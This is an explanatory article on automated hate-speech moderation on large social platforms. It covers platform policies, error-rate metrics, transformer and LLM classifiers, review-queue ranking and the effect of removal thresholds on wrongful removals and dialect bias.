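# Automated hate-speech detection on large social platforms: wrongful removals, dialect bias and the evidence on error rates

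## What platforms remove as hate speech and how errors are counted

Automated hate-speech detection uses machine-learning models to find posts that attack people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Large social platforms run these models on users' posts and remove many posts before anyone has complained about them. Each system relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to be hate speech. Because classifiers make mistakes, a platform may take down a post that did not break its rules (a wrongful removal, or false positive) or leave up one that did (a missed violation, or false negative). Researchers have found that wrongful removals affect some dialects and groups more than others, but the strength of that evidence depends a good deal on what each study counted as an error.

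The first automated filters were lists of forbidden words. A list catches a slur even when the person it was aimed at quotes it in a complaint, and it misses insults that use ordinary words. Classifiers, which learn from posts that people have labelled, came next. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, writes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company still depended mainly on user reports in 2016. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms were quickly adopting automated moderation a month into the pandemic in 2020. The latest tools are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on general text. An operator can give an LLM a written rule and ask whether a post breaks it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided in January 2025 to rely more on user reports for less severe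 violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It was deploying LLMs by mid-2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Platforms still use word lists alongside the newer tools.

### The rules and the law

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, formerly its Hate Speech policy, bans "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. For example, a user may call a religion absurd but may not call its followers insects. Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. The first covers the most serious, including dehumanising comparisons, claims that a group are violent criminals, hopes that its members fall ill or die, Holocaust denial and slurs. The second covers insults, calls for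 exclusion ("No X allowed!") and targeted cursing. The policy protects refugees and migrants only from first-tier attacks.

Meta's policy has many exceptions. Users may repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, and may apply one to themselves. The policy can also allow satire, some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up, arguments for keeping one sex out of certain jobs or spaces, and allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. For slurs and quoted speech, Meta requires the speaker's intention to be clear, and "may remove content" if it isn't. An earlier version of the policy listed phrases such as "I hate" and "I don't respect", aimed at a protected group, as violations. The current list omits them, although the policy's introduction still mentions expressions of contempt. Removing the same post could therefore be correct under the earlier version and doubtful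 under the current one.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers content that promotes violence or hatred against protected groups, which include veterans, victims of a major violent event and those victims' families. YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, but only if the context appears in the video's images or audio. A teacher who uploads a hateful speech and condemns it only in the description does not meet that condition.

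Both rules go well beyond criminal law. According to the European Commission's *Combating hate speech and hate crime*, a 2008 EU law requires member states to criminalise publicly stirring up violence or hatred against people because of their religion, race, colour, descent, or ethnic or national origin. The list omits sexual orientation, sex and disability, though individual countries may add them. The law's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also limits the offence to intentional conduct, whereas Meta reserves the right to remove a post when the writer's intent is unclear.

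The gap is wider still in the United States. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a case about a rock band whose name, The Slants, is a derogatory term, the Supreme Court held that the government may not refuse a trademark because it disparages people, as Teaching American History's *Matal v. Tam* recounts. All eight justices who took part agreed that the First Amendment has no exception for hate speech, according to *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But the First Amendment binds only the government. Private platforms may ban what they like, as the Washington think tank AEI points out. Facebook did so early. The research group The Future of Free Speech (2023) found that the company's first hate speech rule, against "singling out" people by identity, set a much lower bar for prohibiting speech than the incitement standard in the International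 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

In error rates, a removal counts as wrongful only if it was wrong under the platform's own rules. Removing a lawful insult that those rules forbid does not count as an error, even if one objects to the rules.

### What happens to a post

Meta's *Taking action* describes a policy of "remove, reduce and inform", under which the company removes some posts, shows some to fewer people and attaches warnings to others. Rosen wrote that Facebook kept a high score threshold for automatic removal and could reduce the reach of doubtful posts that fell below it. These demotions are hard to audit because Meta applies them to posts that do not quite meet the standard for removal, so it is unclear what would count as a wrongful one. Counts of removals also leave them out.

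Platforms can also penalize the account. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation and can terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days. Losing even one post can hurt people who get work through their accounts. In the Oversight Board case *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, a performer appealed the removal of an Instagram video partly because such posts brought in bookings.

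The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Platforms must also report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

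### One word, several uses

The rules are hardest to apply when they make exceptions for slurs. *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions, covers five posts from 2025 that Meta removed and then restored after the Board raised them. A user in Ecuador had called a friend "my cholo", a common endearment that also has a history as an insult to indigenous and mestizo people. An American video showed a rap battle in which a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's verse with "cracker" in place of the N-word; the user who posted it called it a friendly, artistic exchange. A drag performer in Greece and a Turkish speaker in Berlin had each used a slur for gay men about themselves. The fifth post told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a casteist slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed.

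Any of these words could be an attack if shouted at a stranger. The difference depends on who is speaking, to whom, and their history together, and the text of a post shows little of that. Five hand-picked cases cannot give a rate, and the Board does not specify whether software or a person made each removal. The cases are consistent with Meta's stated procedure, though. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes regional teams that collect at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before it can join the list, and that review the list every year. Reviewers receive guidance on permitted uses, but if context is lacking and no permitted use is evident, "we err towards considering the content violating". This can affect greetings between friends, which often come with no context.

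### Counting mistakes

Take an invented batch of 1,000 posts, of which 20 are hateful. The system removes 15 of those and, by mistake, 10 harmless ones.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rules, here 15 of 25, or 60%. (Meta put its own precision at about 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026, for all its rules together.) Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly removed, here 10 of 980, or about 1%. The same ten mistakes make up 40% of removals but affect only about 1% of harmless posts, so a company and its critics can both quote accurate figures that appear to contradict each other.

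Platforms have long preferred two other measures. One is prevalence, the share of content, or more often of content views, that breaks a rule. Facebook estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw. Facebook (2019) compared the method to measuring pollutants in air, and defended counting views because content does harm by being seen. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) gave the first figure for hate speech, 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. A year later, Rosen reported about 5.

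If the 1,000 invented posts drew 100,000 views, and the hateful ones accounted for 50 of them, prevalence is 0.05%, although 2% of the posts were hateful. If one of the five missed posts then gets another 950 views, prevalence rises to about 1%, while precision and recall do not change. The calculation does not include wrongful removals, so a platform could reach a prevalence of zero by blocking every post on arrival.

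A small percentage can also amount to a large total. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the Australian campaign group the Online Hate Prevention Institute, gives a figure of 577,430 views of hateful material a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or only about six per user. The group's more serious complaint is that Meta does not recognise much of the hate speech that people report to it, so the true level must be higher than the official one.

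The proactive rate is the share of content acted on that the platform found before a user reported it. On Facebook, the rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% in 2020, by Kantor's account, and Rosen put it above 97% in 2021. A high proactive rate does not show that the removals were correct. If the system makes 24 of its 25 removals in the invented batch before any report arrives, the proactive rate is 96% and precision is 60%. If the classifier then gets much worse and removes 100 harmless posts instead of 10, with all the extra removals coming before any report, the proactive rate rises to 99% (114 of 115 removals) while precision falls to 13%.

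The figure also excludes missed posts, as Rosen conceded. Meta says on its *Proactive rate* page that the rate can change for reasons unrelated to detection. In its example, if spammers post one malicious link ten million times and the system recognises the link, the rate rises for as long as the attack lasts.

### Who decides the right answer

Someone had to decide which of the 1,000 posts were hateful. Meta's *Precision* page explains that, for the precision figure it publishes, the company has people label a sample of removed content according to its own policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. Academic researchers more often pay a panel of people, called annotators, to label example posts, and take the majority view. A third option is to ask members of the group that the word or post concerns.

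The choice of who labels the posts can change every figure. Suppose the labels in the table came from members of the affected group, and four of the ten harmless posts contained a slur they recognised as friendly. If a panel of outsiders labelled those four posts as hateful, precision would rise from 60% to 76% and recall from 75% to 79%, while the false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.6%, even though the classifier and the posts were the same.

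Adding reviewers does not necessarily make the precision estimate more accurate. The Oversight Board describes an earlier case involving reclaimed Arabic words in which three moderators each wrongly found a violation. If those three had been labelling a sample for the estimate, the removal would have been counted as correct. Reviewer training can also affect the labels. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review procedures, which altered how people labelled the sample.

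Platforms increasingly use AI models to judge sampled content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), from a team at Pinterest, describes a system in which an LLM labels a daily sample of views and the team checks it against a "gold set" of reference items with trusted labels. Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence. This makes frequent measurement affordable, but people still have to supply the trusted labels, and if the model that removes posts and the model that checks the removals misclassify the same phrase, the error is not counted.

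Company reviewers can judge reasonably well whether the company followed its own rule, but they are worse at judging what a word meant between two speakers of a dialect they do not know. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar has distinctions that other varieties lack ("she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is at work now), and some words that outsiders take for insults are ordinary terms of address in it. Dialect bias is a higher error rate on posts in one dialect than on comparable posts in another. Measuring it requires annotators who can tell which posts are comparable. If an annotator mistakes a friendly AAE greeting for abuse, they will record its removal as correct, and the result will not show the bias.

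## How a self-attention model scores a post and how the score becomes a removal

A classifier takes the text of a post, sometimes with an image and comments, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A second program compares that number with the platform's thresholds and removes the post, sends it to a reviewer or leaves it up. Under Meta's rules, the invented post "immigrants are animals" is a dehumanising comparison. A word list containing "animals" would remove it, but would also remove a harmless post such as "pandas are animals".

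### Turning a post into vectors

Most modern text classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The paper used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (512 in the paper's standard model) that training adjusts until tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without this second vector, the later steps could not distinguish "men hate women" from "women hate men".

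A fixed list of tokens causes problems on social media, where people misspell words on purpose or replace letters with symbols. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that instead reads bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them in proportion to their scores, so training determines which sequences work as units. "1mmigrants" then shares most of its input with "immigrants", whereas a fixed list might break the misspelling into unrelated fragments.

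### How one word changes another

At this stage the vector for "animals" is the same in both posts. Self-attention changes it by mixing in information from the other tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it has learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update "animals", it compares that token's query with the key of every token in the post, including its own. The closer the match, the more of the other token's value goes into the new vector. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation, for all tokens at once, as:

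softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row, producing positive weights that sum to 1.

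In a toy model with d = 2, suppose the query for "animals" is (2, 0). The first entry in each value vector stands for people and the second for other creatures. "Animals" starts out evenly split between the two meanings.

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigrants | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (4, 0) |
| are | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (0, 0) |
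| animals | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (2, 2) |

The new vector for "animals" is 0.768 × (4, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 0) + 0.187 × (2, 2), or about (3.45, 0.37). If "pandas" replaces "immigrants", with the same key but a value of (0, 4), the weights stay the same and the new vector is (0.37, 3.45). The vector for "animals" is therefore close to people in the first post and close to wildlife in the second.

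Dividing by √d stops the dot products from growing as the vectors gain dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the gradients of softmax so small that training makes almost no progress.

The numbers in a real model have no such readable meanings. A real model also runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and repeats the process in layers. Vaswani and colleagues used eight parallel operations in each of six layers. The repetition lets the model combine clues that are further apart, as in "He said immigrants are animals, so I walked out", where both "said" and "walked out" suggest that the writer objects. Models still get such posts wrong. Facebook AI's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020) acknowledges that counterspeech is particularly hard to classify because it can look so similar to the hate speech it answers.

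A self-attention model can use only what is in its input. If a platform gives it only the text of a post, a friendship between the writer and the reader cannot affect the score.

### Learning from labelled posts

Training usually starts with pretraining on a huge body of unlabelled text. Software blanks out words at random and adjusts the model's matrices so that it gets better at predicting the missing ones. Engineers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of posts that people have labelled.

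Fine-tuning requires an output layer, which multiplies the final vector by a list of weights, adds a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the toy model applies weights of (1, −1) and a constant of −1 to the vector for "animals". The post about immigrants gives z = 3.45 − 0.37 − 1 = 2.08 and a score of 0.89. The post about pandas gives z = −4.08 and a score of 0.02.

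During fine-tuning, software compares each score with the annotators' label. The error is usually −log(score) for a post labelled hateful and −log(1 − score) for a post labelled harmless. The post about immigrants has an error of 0.12 if the annotators labelled it hateful and 2.2 if they labelled it harmless. Fine-tuning changes the matrices and the output weights to reduce the total error, so the model comes to reproduce the annotators' judgments, including any mistakes they made about a dialect.

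For a system in commercial use, Lees and colleagues pretrained a model on an equal mix of web text and a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, hiding 15% of the text in runs that averaged 20 bytes. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. The model's output layer takes a single vector, from a dummy token at the start of the text, and can return several scores at once, such as toxicity and obscenity. The model did better on average across 12 languages than an older one that used a fixed list of 200,000 tokens, but slightly worse in English.

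### Systems that companies have described

According to Facebook, in May 2020 it was using XLM, a model it had pretrained on several languages together, and was preparing to adopt a successor, XLM-R. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes how XLM-R learned from text in 100 languages. Adding languages improved results for languages with little text, but beyond a certain number overall performance fell because a model of fixed size had to cover them all.

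According to Facebook AI, sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors whatever their language, so labelled posts in Hindi could improve detection in Spanish. Facebook AI announced in *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) that by November the company was using XLM-R in its hate speech classifiers on Facebook and Instagram. This transfer between languages presumably helps least with words such as "cholo", whose friendly and hostile uses are local.

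Large transformers were too slow to run on every post. Self-attention compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and 8,000 tokens need about 64 million. *Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that a much smaller matrix could approximate the full table of attention weights with little loss of performance. The model compresses the text into a fixed number of summary vectors and compares each token with those. With 256 summaries (an illustrative figure), 8,000 tokens need only about 2 million comparisons. By November 2020, Facebook was analysing billions of posts and other items this way, according to Facebook AI's *How Facebook uses super-efficient AI models to detect hate speech* (2020).

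Text was only part of the input. Facebook had found that a substantial share of hate speech was in photos and videos, and an innocuous caption can turn an innocuous picture into an insult. Its Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE) combined the text and image into one representation. Other classifiers also used the reactions and comments under a post, which add some of the missing context. For example, laughing replies from friends suggest that a post is a joke, although the joke may still be cruel.

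Facebook AI's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) introduces the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO), which changed how the company chose training examples by estimating how much each piece of live content would improve the classifier. Facebook said RIO let it concentrate on violations that its models had previously missed. The stated goal was to protect people from seeing hate speech. The engineers acknowledged that false positives silence people, but did not explain whether or how RIO's measure of success penalised these errors.

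These descriptions may be out of date. Meta's *investing in technology* (2022) still listed XLM-R, Linformer and RIO in January 2022. By March 2026 the company was testing enforcement tools built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch only where the new systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones. The announcement doesn't name any of the 2020 models, so it is unclear which of them still run.

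Perspective API, the best-known classifier outside the platforms, is also closing. It is the system that Lees and colleagues describe, and it is run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017, publishers and researchers have been able to submit text and get back a toxicity score for free. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

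Perspective's toxicity score covers more than hate speech. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and offered a separate score for attacks on identity. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers often used the toxicity score to study hate speech without acknowledging the difference. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering its versions. When an outside team rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Studies that used the same threshold at different times may therefore have measured different things.

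### What a score means

A score of 0.89 does not necessarily mean an 89% chance that the post is hateful. Calibration adjusts scores to match a real quantity, such as the share of posts with that score that break the rules. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw had normalised Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, a far higher proportion than on any ordinary platform.

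Suppose that half the posts in a test set are hateful, and that 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 are hateful, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a platform where 2% of posts are hateful, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which gives about 0.08 to 1, or a 7.5% chance that a post scoring 0.8 is hateful. A moderator who read 0.8 as "probably hateful" would be wrong about more than nine in ten of these posts. This calculation assumes that hateful posts on the platform resemble those in the test set, and that harmless ones do too.

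### From the score to a decision

The simplest enforcement tool is matching, which does not need a score. Facebook checked new posts for exact copies of images and strings of text that it had already removed as hate speech. Matching repeats earlier decisions, including wrong ones. If a reviewer mistook a quotation for an attack, matching can remove the same quotation when other people post it.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence. Classifiers score new content. As in Rosen's account, the platform may remove the highest-scoring posts at once and show doubtful ones to fewer people. Meanwhile, trained reviewers check the doubtful posts and any that users have reported. The platform removes a post if multiple reviewers agree that it breaks the rules, and the user can appeal. The platform may also reconsider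 a post that has become popular, since the replies provide new evidence. All eight contributors worked at Facebook and drew on that experience, but they note that the survey does not describe the company's own system.

Suppose, using invented thresholds, that software removes posts scoring 0.95 or higher and sends those scoring from 0.6 up to 0.95 to a reviewer. "Immigrants are animals" goes to a reviewer under these settings. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.85, the software removes the post without anyone reading it. Facebook at first left every such decision to its reviewers, but by spring 2019 it was letting software remove hate speech automatically "in some limited cases".

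Halevy and colleagues argue that classifiers should err towards flagging too much, because missed violations can do severe harm. Reviewers would then make the final decisions, which only works if there are enough of them to read what the classifiers flag. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that AI already did about half of Meta's content review in June 2026.

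### Ranking the review queue

Reviewers cannot read everything that software flags, so the order of the queue matters. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of how Meta set that order. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 reviewers examined over 2 million items a day, or roughly 130 each. The items came from many separate "risk models", some of which were neural networks trained on reviewers' past decisions and others simple rules that matched particular phrases.

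Meta originally gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, which worked badly when the violations changed. It then ranked everything with WPIE, which was more accurate overall but less precise on particular violations than models designed for them. Avadhanula and colleagues returned to the specialised models and looked for a way to compare their scores, since a 0.8 from one model might be less alarming than a 0.5 from another.

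Their solution learns from the reviewers' latest decisions. Each reviewed post gets a severity, which is zero if the reviewer finds no violation. For each model, and for each range of that model's scores, the system estimates a multiplier that converts scores to severities:

multiplier = sum of (score × severity) / sum of (score²)

Suppose reviewers check three posts that a hate speech model scored at 0.8 and find one violation, of severity 10. The multiplier is 8/1.92, or about 4.2. They also check three posts that a phrase rule scored at 0.5 and find two violations, each of severity 10, which gives a multiplier of 10/0.75, or about 13.3. The next post that the hate speech model scores at 0.8 has a predicted severity of 3.3. The next post that the phrase rule scores at 0.5 has a predicted severity of 6.7, so it goes first despite its lower raw score. If several models flag the same post,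 the system uses the highest prediction.

The system learns a post's severity only if someone reviews it. If a new model's posts always sat at the bottom of the queue, the system could never measure how useful the model is. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler's choice between a slot machine that has paid well and an untried one. Meta's system adds a bonus to the multiplier of any model with few reviewed posts, and the bonus shrinks as reviews accumulate. The system updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight.

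The arrangement proved useful after the 2021 European football final, when people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that were inoffensive elsewhere. Retraining a large model would have taken too long, so Meta's engineers wrote a small one that looked for those emojis in discussions of football and combined this with an analysis of the comment's sentiment. The system could quickly learn how much weight to give the small model, and to stop giving it weight when the abuse died down.

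Meta's measure of a post's importance, which it calls integrity value, is (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. For example, a mild insult might have 10,000 expected views and a severity of 1, and a vicious one 50 expected views and a severity of 20. With a constant of 100, their values are 10,100 and 3,000. With a constant of 1,000, they are 11,000 and 21,000, so the vicious insult ranks first. The choice of constant therefore helps determine whether reviewers see popular posts or severe ones first. In practice the system ranks posts by how fast their value is rising, which favours those that are spreading now. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a related queue whose ranking also depends on how long each item will take to review.

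Meta tested the system against WPIE for 12 days in August 2021, covering more than 2.1 million reviews. Integrity value rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that matching this gain with the old system would have taken reviewers about 780,000 extra hours a year.

The interval is wide, and the test covered all types of violation together, so the benefit for hate speech could be larger or smaller. More importantly, the measure counts reviewers' decisions as correct and has no penalty for removing a harmless post. If reviewers consistently mistook a friendly use of a slur for an attack, the system would raise the multiplier of whichever model flagged it, and more such posts would reach the front of the queue. The result shows that Meta used its reviewers' time more effectively by its own definition of a violation, but it is not evidence about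 wrongful removals.

### Giving a language model the written rule

An LLM also uses self-attention, but the operator can put the platform's rule and the user's post into the same input. The model can then use the wording of an exception for reclaimed slurs while it processes the slur. A fine-tuned classifier learns the rule only indirectly, from thousands or millions of labelled examples.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by Spotify researchers, compares the two approaches. In the older one, policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to posts, and engineers train a model on the results. If the policy changes, the old labels may be wrong, and relabelling the posts is often impractical. With an LLM, policy staff edit the instructions instead. They still need labelled posts to check whether the model applies the new rule as intended, but far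 fewer than training requires.

The instructions can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policies and 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a smaller network that publishes its posts and moderation labels as open data. They gave several models increasing amounts of Bluesky's policy and tested them on 4,000 posts that team members had labelled by hand. When the models received detailed rules and exceptions as well as the category names, they flagged roughly half as many posts, which was closer to the number that humans flagged.

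On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure and was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky. But nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, while Bluesky flagged no harmless posts. Gemini may be an improvement if a person checks each flagged post, but it may be worse if software removes them all.

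The sample is also limited because only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, a figure that includes pornography and self-harm. Bluesky relies on human moderators to label intolerance, so the study did not compare an LLM with a hate speech classifier. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This is somewhat reassuring, but those accounts are not the most likely to use a reclaimed slur.

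Cost is the main argument for keeping small classifiers. The Perspective model that Lees and colleagues deployed has about 102 million adjustable numbers, while Gemma 4, the best open model in the Bluesky test, has 31 billion. With the full policy, Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute. Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, or roughly 0.7 to 1.2 cents each, depending on how much of the policy the team included. At those prices a billion posts would cost $6.5 million to $12 million, and Avadhanula and colleagues put the volume on Meta's platforms at billions of items a day. A company that runs its own model would pay less, but it still makes sense to have a cheap classifier pick out the doubtful posts and the LLM read only those.

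Unlike a classifier, which returns only a score such as 0.89, an LLM can also name the rule it applied, and a user can dispute that on appeal. The model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict. Still, Majumdar and colleagues found that the explanations varied in an informative way. When Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, reached the same verdict, they tended to cite the same parts of the policy. In a typical disagreement, Gemma labeled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the exceptions. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules appeared in neither model's explanations.

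A weakness specific to this method is its sensitivity to how the policy is worded. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed. They reworded the policy in several ways while keeping its meaning almost the same. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a long-winded one. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, produced nearly equal accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led the model to different decisions on some requests.

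This hardly affects a platform's average accuracy, but it matters to the person whose post is removed, because an editor's choice of punctuation may have decided the case. The test used playlist requests, which are very different from arguments on Facebook, and a model that was small even by the standards of early 2025. The newer models that Majumdar and colleagues tested were steadier, with 95–96% of their verdicts unchanged when the team varied the amount of policy text. The verdict still depended on that amount for four or five posts in a hundred.

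Errors are also harder to trace than with a classifier, where engineers can at least look for the mislabelled examples. A wrong decision may come from an ambiguous sentence in the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or both. Palla and colleagues recommend that companies keep a record of every change to the instructions.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the more basic objection that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and therefore needs deliberation and appeals as well as a written rule. This is persuasive for cases that depend on the relationship between speakers, because an LLM can apply an exception for friendly use only if the input shows that the use was friendly.

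### What the companies have not disclosed

Meta said in March 2026 that its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online and understand regional slang. The announcement does not name the models, publish their instructions or give the threshold for automatic removal. It includes early test results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but no error rate for hate speech. In earlier work, Avadhanula and colleagues explain the review queue in detail but do not define the "unambiguously violating" content that they say Meta removes automatically.

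Halevy and colleagues argue that some of this secrecy is justified because people who want to spread abuse would exploit what they learned. That is a fair reason to withhold a threshold or a list of signals, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates for each language or dialect, which would do little to help someone evade the filter.

The Oversight Board had early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system, as it disclosed in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board expects LLMs to reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data, but it warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has called for data that would let others judge their performance. In October 2026 it was still collecting public comments for a report on the subject.

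Outsiders also lack information about smaller systems. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues filled in part of the policy with rules from Hive, the company that supplies Bluesky's automated labels. Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's training data. Once Perspective closes, nobody outside the company will be able to use the model to score new sentences. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, so some study of its errors can continue.

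## Why rare hate speech and a single threshold lead to wrongful removals

Companies publish few error rates for hate speech, but one can calculate how many wrongful removals a given rate would produce. A classifier that almost never flags a harmless post can still be wrong in a large share of its removals, because harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones.

### A billion posts

Precision depends on prevalence (p, counted here as a share of posts, not views), recall (r) and the false positive rate (f). Out of N posts, Np are hateful and the classifier removes Npr of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it removes N(1 − p)f of those. Dividing correct removals by all removals gives:

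precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

A hypothetical platform has a billion posts, of which 0.02% are hateful. Its classifier removes 80% of hateful posts (its recall) and 0.01% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore removes 160,000 of the 200,000 hateful posts and misses 40,000. It also removes about 100,000 of the 999.8 million harmless posts. Of the roughly 260,000 posts removed, about 62% are hateful (the classifier's precision).

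The classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it handles correctly, is 99.986%, but a platform that removed nothing would score 99.98%. Any error rate calculated over all content looks similarly small. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter of 2025, which could still mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

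On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, the invented classifier's precision would be 99.99%. Ordinary platforms have far less hate speech than that, but possibly more than 0.02%. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages. At that prevalence, the invented classifier's precision would be 96%. The real classifiers they tested performed much worse, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

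About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. If Twitter had removed all of that 3.2%, only about 4.5% of the removals would have been correct (half of the 0.29% of tweets that were hateful, divided by 3.2%). This figure is rough because it combines averages across languages. Hateful tweets were still about 16 times as common in that group as on the platform overall, so the scores are useful for deciding what human reviewers should read first.

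### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by raising its threshold. The table shows three settings for the invented platform, with made-up error rates for the low and high ones.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.05% | 180,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 26% |
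| Middle | 80% | 0.01% | 160,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 62% |
| High | 60% | 0.002% | 120,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 86% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids removing 80,000 harmless posts but leaves up another 40,000 hateful ones. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for a given classifier, because every post that scores above a high threshold also scores above a lower one. Raising the threshold can therefore only reduce the removals of both harmless and hateful posts. A better classifier can reduce both wrongful removals and missed hate speech.

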